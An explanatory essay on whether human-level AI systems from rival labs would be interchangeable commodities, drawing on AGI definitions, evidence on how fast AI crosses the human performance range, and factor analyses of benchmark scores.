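# Whether AGI Would Be a Commodity: How Far Human-Level AI Systems Would Differ, and What That Means for the Labs

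## What it would mean for human-level AI to be a commodity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does roughly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Several companies, known as labs, are trying to build one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Suppose three of them succeed, and each system is about as able overall as a good human employee. An insurance firm could use any of the three to read contracts, repair old software and answer policyholders. AGI would be a commodity if it made little difference to buyers like this firm which system they chose.

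AGI would be a commodity if buyers did not care which lab's system they used, so that labs competed on price. Wheat is the textbook case of a commodity. A miller buys the grade he wants wherever it is cheapest, and no farmer can charge extra for his name. If instead one AI system reads contracts better and another writes better software, choosing a system is more like hiring a professional, and each lab can charge more to the buyers its system suits.

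### How labs make and sell models

Labs today sell large language models, which they make in two stages. In pre-training, the lab adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts very large amounts of text well. In post-training, the lab trains the model further on worked examples, graded answers and tasks with checkable results, which shapes its skills and manner. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes developing a leading model as a multi-billion-dollar undertaking. The lab pays that sum once, however many customers it finds. Each answer then adds a marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, which is mostly computing.

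Consumers usually reach a model through a chat application. Companies more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the lab's computers. The lab bills them by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Labs also sell the model inside an agent harness, software such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code that breaks a large project into tasks the model can handle. A lab can instead publish the model's parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. Meta does both. According to *Edition 15* of Patience's newsletter (2026), it released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later released an open-weight one, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters.

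### Level and profile

Two systems can be equally good overall and still be good at different things. A system's general level is its overall ability, summed up in one number across many tests. Its capability profile is the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across separate skills. Here are invented scores, out of 100, for the three systems on offer to the insurance firm:

| System | Contracts | Software | Letters | Memory of past cases | Average | Lowest |
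|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

All three systems have the same general level. A firm that only wants contracts read should prefer B or C to A, while a firm whose claims take years should avoid C. Economists call this horizontal differentiation, meaning that products of similar overall quality suit different buyers or tasks. In vertical differentiation, every buyer considers one product better than another. For example, a fourth system with 90 in all four columns would be better than A for every buyer, and nobody would choose A at the same price.

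A product can have vertical differences, meaning differences in quality, and still be a commodity. Contraptions' *Commodity Intelligence* likens language models to portfolios of coal, gold and potatoes, goods that come in grades of quality. Buyers don't care who sells a given grade, and prices reflect the differences in quality between grades. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives the price of a million output tokens as $1.15 for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and $25 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6. This gap of more than twenty times is consistent with a market in two grades, though it rules out the idea that buyers saw the two models as the same good.

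Horizontal differences would make AI systems unlike wheat, because no single ranking of the systems would hold for all buyers. Windows on Theory's *The shape of AGI* gives some reason to expect such differences. It argues that no one number captures general intelligence, or even the intelligence that a particular job takes, and that a model at "50% human performance" would probably have a mix of skills, some above human level and some far below it. If so, two labs' models could have the same average but different mixes of skills.

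### Two kinds of definition

How much AGI systems can differ depends on the definition of AGI. Some published definitions set a standard for overall performance and allow gaps in individual skills, while others require a minimum in every skill.

An early and influential proposal for defining AGI allows a system to fall short on some tasks. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A "Competent AGI" performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" at least at the 90th. The comparison group for each task includes only people who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues expected abilities to be uneven, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks. They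 chose not to specify what share of tasks a system must master, though they thought it would be very high and probably short of 100%. OpenAI's charter, one of nine earlier formulations they reviewed, is similarly loose, since it refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work".

Because an AGI only has to do "most" tasks, two systems could both qualify and still fail at different ones. If the bar were 90 tasks in 100, one system could fail the first ten and another the last ten. A buyer who needed one of those twenty tasks would care which system they got.

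*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more strictly, as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that underlies most modern intelligence tests. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, and storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories.

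Only a score of 100% counts as AGI on this scale. Because no ability can contribute more than ten points, a system can reach 100% only with full marks on every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, therefore interprets the standard as parity across the whole profile. Below 100%, however, the score is an ordinary average, so strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for long-term memory still gets nine points from the two combined. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

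Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned the disagreement into a formula. For skill scores s₁ to sₙ, take

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The insurance firm's three systems all have an ordinary average of 80, but their harmonic means are 80 for A, 75 for B and 50 for C. For GPT-5's ten scores, the formula gives 58% at p = 1 (a point above the figure Hendrycks and colleagues report) and zero at p = −1. Fourati's preferred summary, the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1, is 24% for GPT-5.

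The harmonic mean is zero because one score is zero, so this harsh verdict depends heavily on a single test. Which exponent suits a buyer depends on whether the weakness has a workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers make up for missing long-term memory by putting whole collections of documents into the model's working memory for each request, but judge this costly and inadequate for work that builds on days or weeks of context. A firm can therefore go by something like the average if its tasks are short, but has to look at the lowest score if they are long.

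An AGI is usually taken to be a system that does roughly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. This sets a minimum for nearly every skill but no maximum, so two AGIs could still differ greatly. Stricter definitions make the systems that satisfy them look more alike on tests. If AGI means full marks on every human-level test, any two AGIs have the same scores by definition. But those tests don't measure ability above the human level, so a system slightly better than an educated adult at mathematics and one better than any living mathematician would both score ten out of ten.

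The buyer's standard is also useful for a market question. The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, by 4 gravitons, compares AGI to a word processor. People don't need a scientific theory of word processing to know that the term means a machine that does a bundle of tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone. Different products can meet that standard, and buyers will have them well before any system gets full marks in everything.

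### Four claims that sound like one

Discussions of AI and commodities tend to run several claims together. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, a blog post that goes on to dispute the conclusion, sums up the critics of the labs like this: the models work at roughly the same level of expertise, so they are interchangeable, so they are commodities like oats or coal, so competition pushes the price down to marginal cost and nobody should make a profit. There are four separate claims in that chain:

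1. The systems have the same general level.
2. They have the same capability profile.
3. Buyers treat them as interchangeable.
4. Their sellers earn no profit.

Each claim on the list can be true while the next is false. Systems A, B and C, for example, have the same general level but quite different profiles. A chart that shows the leading models' scores within a few points of one another is evidence about their level, but people often offer it as evidence for the other claims too.

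Buyers may not be indifferent between two systems even if their profiles are identical. Suppose the insurance firm has used one system for two years. The system is connected to the firm's records and holds notes on thousands of old claims, and the staff know how to phrase requests to it. Moving to a rival with exactly the same skills would take months of work. The money, time or quality a buyer loses by changing systems is called a switching cost, and it can tie the buyer to one seller.

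Sellers of a commodity can profit even when buyers don't care which seller they buy from. Refiners buy a given grade of crude oil from whoever has it, but a producer whose oil is cheap to pump keeps the difference between its costs and the market price.

Buyers may also treat systems with different profiles as interchangeable if the task is easy enough for all of them, as sorting incoming mail would be for A, B and C. So AI can be a commodity for sorting mail but not for drafting a reinsurance treaty. Whether it is a commodity can also depend on who counts as the buyer. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans points out that software developers have good reasons to choose one cloud computing service over another, while the people who use the finished application don't know or care which service it runs on.

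### The case that models are becoming commodities

Evans is also the best-known advocate of the commodity view. *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reported Evans's talk at a *Fortune* conference in London in May 2025. Evans said that models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were becoming commodities, and that the labs' only moat, or lasting advantage that protects profits from rivals, was access to capital. He saw no network effect like the one that made Windows more useful to each user as more people used it. He argued that anyone with enough money could build a competitive model, and cited as proof the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he said had done so for about $1.6 billion.

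These reasons mainly concern the models' general level. They explain why no lab can stay far above the others, but not whether the labs' models are good at the same things. Evans addressed this in 2026 in *Ways to think about token pricing*, where he wrote that the labs use mostly the same science and training data and get mostly the same results. That argument covers the models' profiles of strengths as well as their general level. He was also more guarded than he had been in London. He thought current market dynamics pointed towards low-margin commodity infrastructure unless something changed. One change he named was that frontier models, those at or near the highest general level available at the time, might diverge and take clear leads in different fields, which would give their makers lasting power over prices.

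Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* takes the opposing view that AI will not become a pure commodity even if many labs compete at the frontier, because specialization and computing resources will always give some labs an edge in some areas.

Both sides are describing the models of 2025 and 2026, so applying either view to human-level systems takes further argument. The first question is whether several labs' systems would be at the human level at the same time. If one lab's system passed that level years before the others, no firm would ever choose among three equals. If several are there together, the next questions are how much systems of similar overall ability differ and how long those differences last. How long they last depends on how fast rivals copy a lead, and on whether learning on the job and AI-run research would make systems more or less alike.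 Those answers should come before any analysis of how buyers choose, what their choices would do to the labs' profits, and how the labs' response would affect competition and safety.

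## Whether AI systems would gather at the human level

Several labs' systems could be at the human level at the same time if that level were an attractor. An attractor is a level of ability that systems tend to reach and then stay at, because something pulls them towards it or slows them down once they arrive. Even if the human level isn't an attractor, the systems could be there together if they passed through it slowly.

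Anyone who expects AI systems to gather at the human level has to identify a cause that would slow their progress there. People often assume this slowdown without arguing for it. They define AGI by a threshold, such as doing nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do, and then picture the labs' systems collecting at that threshold, each about as good as a person and therefore about as good as the others. But meeting a definition doesn't stop a system from improving, just as becoming a legal adult at eighteen, as people do in many countries, doesn't stop them from getting older. A lab whose system meets a definition of AGI has the same computers and training methods as the day before, and the same reasons to keep improving the system.

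### Skills that mature at different times

Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, gave a reason to doubt that AI systems would gather at the human level. If a system's skills develop independently and at different rates, then by the time it gains the last human skill, it will be far past the human level in many others. A human-level system built in 2015, for example, would have been much better than people at arithmetic. Grace therefore thought the term "human-level" was misleading. It suggests a machine that competes with people on equal terms, but people would usually consider a machine at least as skilled as a human in every way to be extremely superhuman.

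Suppose 100 stands for the human level in each of five skills. Labs A and B have systems with opposite strengths, and each system gains 20 points a year in every skill:

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A today | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 66 |
| B today | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 66 |
| A after three years | 160 | 140 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 126 |
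| B after three years | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 126 |

Neither system ever has the even scores that "human-level" suggests. After three years, both average 126 and have no skill below the human level of 100, so they meet even a strict definition of AGI, yet they differ by 60 points on both the first and last skills. After 1.7 years, both would meet a looser definition that requires only an average of 100, but A's scores at that point are 134, 114, 94, 84 and 74.

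However, a buyer may not care about the 60 points. A competent person checking that invoices add up already gets nearly every one right, so for a firm that needs this done, a score of 160 is worth no more than a score of 100. A and B are equivalent for that firm after three years, and it can buy the cheaper one. A firm that searches software for security flaws would benefit from the more able system, because it finds more flaws. Grace's argument therefore shows that systems would differ, but not that buyers would pay for the difference. Whether they would pay depends on the level at which extra ability stops being useful for a given job, which may be below, at or far above the human level.

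Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, question whether there is a human level to gather at, because they deny that intelligence lies on a single scale. They accept that if it did, a system going from below people to above them would have to pass the human point, though it could still have an unhuman mix of strengths. But any overall score, they argue, depends on how one sorts tasks into types and how heavily one weights each type, and for every set of weights there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Systems A and B, for example, tie at 126 with equal weights, but if the first skill counts double, A averages about 132 and B about 122. Whether two labs' systems are at the same level therefore depends partly on the weights chosen.

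Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities without ever being humanlike overall. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" and observes that their makers would have to dumb them down in some respects to match a normal adult.

This is a good argument that AI systems will differ from people, but not that they will differ from one another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the strangeness of AI to its architecture, its training data and the way developers optimize it. Rival labs could have much the same architecture and data, so their systems could be strange in the same way.

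Windows on Theory, the blog of the computer scientist Boaz Barak, gives an example of how this might look. GPT-4 scored above the median on a long list of school examinations, which few people could do. Yet it lost at tic-tac-toe even when told to play its best, and didn't recognize that it had lost. Anthropic's Claude 2 also lost, and declared a draw. One game is thin evidence, and both models date from 2023, but they came from different labs and shared a weakness that hardly any person with their exam results would have.

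### How long systems would take to cross the human range

If nothing stops AI systems at the human level, whether they gather there depends on how long they take to pass through it. If they take ten years to go from the ability of a weak worker to that of the best, a lab one year behind the leader will have a system in that range alongside the leader's for nine years, and buyers will have plenty of time to compare the two. If they take six months, the leader's system will leave the range six months before the follower's enters it.

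The best-known argument that AI would cross the human range quickly is that the range is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew a chart of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. He wrote that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by minor genetic adjustments at most, while the design of a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum post, credits the chart jointly to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart in 2006 and thought Einstein belonged much further to the right.

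The chart is about the distance between brain designs. It supports a prediction about time only if we also assume that small differences in design take little work to engineer. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* states and disputes this assumption, mainly using records of how long computers took to get from poor human performance to the best.

AI took decades to cross the range of human skill in several games. Chess programs needed about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years for that game. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts gives about 20 years from beginner to high professional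 level.

AI crossed the human range much faster in other tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs that sort photographs into categories took over 14 years to match an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, computers went from the lower end of champion level to beating the best player in two or three years.

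Go belongs in both groups, depending on where one starts counting. The blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took twenty years to rise from below the level of heavily handicapped children to above every human, but only six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating a world champion. Firms don't employ beginners at Go or contract law, so the range of ability that matters for a market in AI workers starts with the least able person anyone pays to do the job. That range is shorter than the one from beginner to champion, so the headline figures of thirty to fifty years overstate how long rival systems would be in it together.

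None of these programs stopped improving at the human level. Chess programs had kept improving for about 11 years after passing the best players by the time of the AI Impacts study. Draughts programs beat the best humans in 1994 and kept improving until 2007, when researchers solved the game. Some programs passed through the range of human ability slowly and others quickly, but slow progress through that range is not evidence that something keeps systems there.

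How far the records apply to language models is uncertain. Most of the records concern board games, and AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of the cases last changed in October 2022, lists no task that involves writing or conversation. AI Impacts also warns against inferring much from the spread of human ability, which looks wide because the best researchers in a laboratory often produce at least ten times as much as the least productive. Each generation inherits new harmful mutations, so people would vary in ability whether or not a better brain was hard to design. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but an engineer can't learn from that how to make it better. The same consideration weakens the argument from similar brains, because a broken brain has nearly the same structure as a working one.

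Windows on Theory gives a reason to expect language models to cross the human level slowly. Their ability has grown roughly with the logarithm of the computing used to train them, so each equal gain in ability multiplies the computing required. GPT-4 used an estimated 100 times as much as GPT-3.5, and the essay compares the improvement to the difference between a high-school student and a college student. It expects the computing that a fixed budget buys to grow tenfold every five to ten years, so a lab that doesn't raise its spending would wait a long time for each such gain. Labs that spend more each year would cross faster.

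Performance on a whole job also rises more smoothly than performance on the individual skills it takes. If a job takes ten skills, and an AI system goes from 0 to 100 on one of them each year, its average score rises by only 10 points a year for a decade.

A reader of the essay objected that improvements in method can invalidate such projections. Researchers had estimated in 2021 that a score of 40% on a set of competition mathematics problems would take a model with 10³⁵ parameters if methods stayed the same. Two years later GPT-4 scored 73% with step-by-step reasoning and the ability to run code. The author agreed that new methods steepen the curve but didn't think they change its shape. He concluded that AI systems will remain "incomparable to humans" well after AGI, possibly for longer than it took to build AGI. In this view, AI keeps improving along a straight line, and the human level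 is not a special point on it.

People who see AI as a "normal technology" expect it to have major effects but cause no sudden break. They don't consider AGI a milestone, because a lab's announcement that its system meets some definition doesn't change any firm's position. A firm still has to find products that suit its work, retrain its staff and reorganize, which took decades with electricity and computers. If this view is right, buyers' use of AI could stay near the human level long after the systems have passed it. A firm might spend years fitting AI into work designed for people while the labs' best systems went far beyond what that work requires.

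### What could hold systems near the human level

AI progress could slow near the human level for three reasons: systems are trained on human work, their test scores are measured against people's, and customers want substitutes for human workers. These factors would make systems similar in different ways.

Suppose that labs A and B still gain 20 points a year in any skill below 100, but only 5 a year above it. After three years, A's scores are 115, 110, 105, 102.5 and 100, B's are the same in reverse order, and the largest gap between them has shrunk from 60 points to 15. Suppose instead that every skill gains 20 points a year, but each lab stops work when its average reaches 100. Their averages then match, but the largest gap is still 60 points. Slower progress above the human level in each skill therefore makes the labs' skill profiles more similar, which stopping at a given average does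 not.

Language models might improve quickly at each skill until they match a competent person, and slowly after that, because labs train them largely on text, examples and grades that come from people. This material contains a lot of ordinary work, little outstanding work, and nothing better than the best that humans have done.

The slowdown would be stronger in some skills than in others. A computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming, so a lab can let a model make many attempts and train it on the ones that succeed, including any that are better than the human examples. The lab has to rely on people's examples and preferences for skills that a computer can't check, such as finding the right tone for a letter of condolence.

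Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the main reply, argues that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a web page might contain the line "10,403, 101, 103", a number followed by its two prime factors. The writer could start with the factors and multiply them. A model that predicts the text from left to right gets 10,403 first and has to find the factors, which is much harder when the numbers are large. Similarly, scientists can report the result of an experiment they have run, but the model has to predict it. So the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached the human level.

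Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that rewarding superhuman prediction doesn't show that any actual model can achieve it. That seems right, and it allows for progress to slow near the human level, though not to stop. Another reader remarked in 2024 that the question was coming to matter less in practice, since labs by then trained models on much besides human text. The more labs can train this way, the less progress would slow near the human level.

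Where the brake works, it would slow progress in much the same skills at every lab, because all the labs can draw on the same public text and all can check a proof more easily than they can judge a letter. The likely result is systems that are far above people in the same few subjects and close to people in the rest. The labs' systems would not all gather at the human level, but they would be more alike than Grace's argument suggests, since it allows skills to develop at different rates in each lab.

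Tests scored against people can make AI systems look closer to the human level than they are, since full marks hide any ability above it. Such tests can also slow real progress, because labs compare training methods by their results, and a test can't show which method is best once they all lead to full marks. Human graders have a similar limit, since a lawyer can't reliably reward the better of two arguments if both are beyond her understanding.

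Labs can get round this limit where systems can compete directly against each other. In October 2017 DeepMind pitted a new version of its Go program AlphaGo against the one that had defeated the world's top-ranked player that May, and the new version won 89 games out of 100. The lab could measure the improvement even though no human player was good enough to test it. Where neither a contest nor an automatic check is possible, tests with a human ceiling would limit each skill separately and so make systems' profiles more similar. But a lab that aims for a high total over a collection of tests can gain points wherever they are easiest to get, so two labs' systems might have similar totals and quite different profiles.

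Demand could also keep AI systems near the human level, because firms have jobs designed for people and might mainly want a cheaper way to fill them. Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer $60,000 a year and a system that does the job equally well costs $40,000. If the number of claims is fixed, a more able system saves the insurer little more, but cutting the cost of running the system to $10,000 saves another $30,000. A lab selling to that insurer would have good reason to work on cost rather than ability. Grace distinguished between a machine that can do what a human does at any price and one that can do it at the price of a human. The first could come years before the second, and in those years a lab might put its effort into making human-level work cheaper.

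Demand of this kind sets a minimum for every skill the job needs, since a system that reads policies well but can't write to customers can't replace a claims handler. It gives labs no reason to remove strengths above the minimum, but the buyer gets no value from them. Two systems that meet every minimum could therefore have different strengths and still be interchangeable in the job, as A and B are for the firm that wants its invoices checked.

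The strength of this brake would depend on how many jobs are like that. In research, where some people produce ten times as much as others, a firm would pay for more than ordinary ability. Windows on Theory also expects firms to reorganize their work around what AI does well, rather than use it as a direct replacement for workers. Many translation businesses already have a computer write the first draft and a human translator check it. A firm that reorganizes this way cares about the strengths of the particular system it builds on, and can't assume that a rival system with the same average ability would fit.

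Competition could also make AI systems less alike. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that limited resources favour specialists. A system that uses all its capacity for a narrow task should usually do it better than one that must also cover unrelated tasks, and buyers will neglect the systems that do worse. They also consider human ability a poor target, because evolution made people good at what mattered for survival and bad at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but in their view he is not objectively good at chess, because it is no longer especially difficult to write a program that plays far better.

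Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which they summarize as the claim that no single learning method works best for every problem. The theorem doesn't rule out one system that is best at everything a firm wants done, because firms pay for only a small part of all possible problems, and many of the tasks they pay for have a lot in common. Someone who reads contracts well, for example, will probably read insurance policies well too. The argument from limited resources is better, but its strength depends on how much improving a system at one skill weakens it at another. If the loss is large, labs will choose different specialities, and their systems will have different profiles even if competition keeps the averages close. Labs have little reason to specialize if the loss is small, since a general system can then match the specialists.

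### A jump past the human level

The arguments so far assume that ability grows by degrees. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a forum post, argues that a system either has a core of general intelligence or doesn't, and that once it does, its abilities "will skyrocket".

The post compares this core to a property of computers called Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, while one that falls slightly short can't, however fast it is. General intelligence, on this view, is the ability to understand any kind of system and work out how to reach a goal in it without long trial and error. A language model without the core relies on a vast stock of problem-solving routines acquired in training. It can combine and adapt these routines but can't develop new ones.

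The post allows for a short period near the human level. A system might have the core but give it little computing power, use it rarely, or let old habits override it. Such a "weak AGI" would behave much like the systems before it. The post compares this to *Homo sapiens*, who hunted and gathered for thousands of years before building civilizations. But labs already train their models with far more computing power than the core may need. The author therefore thinks that the first system to acquire the core could become strongly superhuman within a few steps of a single training run.

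If this view is right, there may never be a market in human-level systems. The first lab to build the core would have a far more able product than any other lab. If several labs built it, their systems would be equally general, because the view holds that the core is general in the same way wherever it appears. The systems could still differ greatly in how much computing the core had and how well they used it. They would then have similar strengths and weaknesses but different overall levels of ability, and every buyer would prefer the same system if prices were equal.

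The analogy with computers is weaker than it looks, because a cheap phone and a supercomputer can both carry out any computation in principle but differ greatly in what they can do in practice. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defend the generality of the human brain by arguing that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they actually have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, arguing that there is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence because every system is narrow in some ways and general to some degree.

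Slow progress in chess and Go is consistent with the idea of a core, since chess programs have no such core and so weren't expected to jump. The post also concedes that it is very hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether the core is present until the system is superhuman, which makes the view difficult to test in advance. Evidence against it would have to come from systems that clearly develop new methods for unfamiliar problems and still improve gradually. The case for expecting a jump would weaken as labs built more such systems.

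## How to measure differences between systems of similar overall ability

Researchers have several ways to measure how much systems with the same general level of ability differ in their profiles of strengths and weaknesses. These methods were developed on today's models but would work just as well on human-level ones. The data is a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark (a standard test run on many models), and a score in each cell where someone has run the test.

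### Splitting a score into parts

A factor model treats each score in the table as a sum of four parts:

score = d + a·g + b·h + noise

Here d is an average model's score on the test, so it is low for a hard test. The model's general level is g, and a is how many points each unit of g adds on this test. The model may also have a second trait, h, such as being better at software than its general level would suggest. The weight b is how much that trait affects the score, and it is negative if models with the trait tend to do worse on the test. Noise is everything else, including luck in which questions the test contains.

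Suppose a software test has d = 50, a = 2 and b = 3, and a mathematics test has d = 40, a = 2 and b = −3. Systems P and Q both have a general level of 5, but P's level on the second trait is +2 and Q's is −2. Without noise, P scores 50 + 10 + 6 = 66 in software and 40 + 10 − 6 = 44 in mathematics, while Q scores 54 and 56. Both average 55, but they differ by 12 points on each test. If the second trait were zero for every system, two systems with the same general level would differ only by noise.

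Researchers have to estimate these traits from the scores, usually by principal component analysis. They first subtract each test's average from its column, which removes d. They then find the weights, one per test, that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible across models. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, since otherwise bigger weights would always give more variation.) This weighted sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

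Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and a component's share of variance is its variance divided by the total variance of all the tests. For two tests with equal variance and a correlation of r, the first component's share is (1 + r)/2. That is 50% if the tests are uncorrelated and 100% if they rank and space the models identically. A large share means that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. If the weights are also all positive, it makes sense to interpret the component as general level.

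### What researchers found

Most of the variation in models' test scores reflects their general level of ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes from one developer. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. The first principal component, which reflects general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component mostly reflected mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming. Two earlier studies they cite had similar results. One found that a single factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards, and the other found that three factors explained 82% on a third.

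These 77 models had not been post-trained, but Ruan and colleagues got similar results when they included models that had been, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to newer and more varied tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. In the data behind the index, the first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on every test listed. That is a smaller share than in the 2024 study, perhaps because the tests now included operating a computer, playing games and understanding video.

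The second component gave high weights to tests in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst saw this odd combination and said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

This "Claudiness" is real but faint. When Epoch AI compared its components with those from random data of the same shape, the second component was only borderline significant and the later ones looked like noise. Epoch AI also filled the table's many empty cells with estimates from the five most similar models, which could strengthen existing patterns. The result is still more credible than most borderline results because Anthropic was widely known to have concentrated on software.

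The analysis also describes two worlds in which one component would dominate. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a lab can only raise or lower everything together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and labs work on all of them at once. Both worlds produce similar benchmark tables, but they differ in what they imply for AGI. Rival systems at the same level would have the same profile in the deep world, but in the contingent world this would happen only if the labs put the same effort into the same skills, which any lab could choose not to do. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since a lab that concentrated on software got a model that was exceptional at software but not at advanced mathematics.

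Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, approached the question from the other direction. They assumed that each model has only one ability and looked at where this assumption failed. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs.

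Predictions based on one number per model were accurate, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors depended partly on which lab made the model. Claude models did better than predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two labs optimize for different things.

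### Why one factor can dominate and still say little about rivals

A factor that explains most of the differences among all models may explain little of the difference between this year's leaders. Suppose that across every model since 2019, general level has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points, and everything else that affects scores has a standard deviation of 3. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so general level's share is

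10² / (10² + 3²) = 100/109 = 92%

Among this year's frontier models, general level may have a standard deviation of only 2, because the weak models are gone. If the rest is still 3, the share becomes

2² / (2² + 3²) = 4/13 = 31%

Among models of similar overall ability, individual strengths and weaknesses are just as large as among models in general, but they account for most of the variation. Statisticians call this restriction of range. A child's age, for example, predicts reading ability well across a whole primary school but poorly within one class.

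Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks, but warns that the figure depends on how widely the models' release dates are spread. Its data for one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, and may well rank them differently from other benchmarks. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40 and GPT-5 has 2.65, while the top ten models are all within about 0.2 of one another.

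When the first component explains 80% of the variance in scores, that is mostly because new, large models beat old, small ones. It doesn't mean that rival labs' models are 80% the same. A buyer choosing between two current models needs to know how much their scores differ after adjusting for overall ability, and whether that difference is larger than the noise.

### Comparing two rivals

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were two of the leading models of September 2026. In Lee's ECI breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software tests alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Astra was two points ahead overall but three behind in software, so Fable was five points stronger in software relative to their overall scores. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics.

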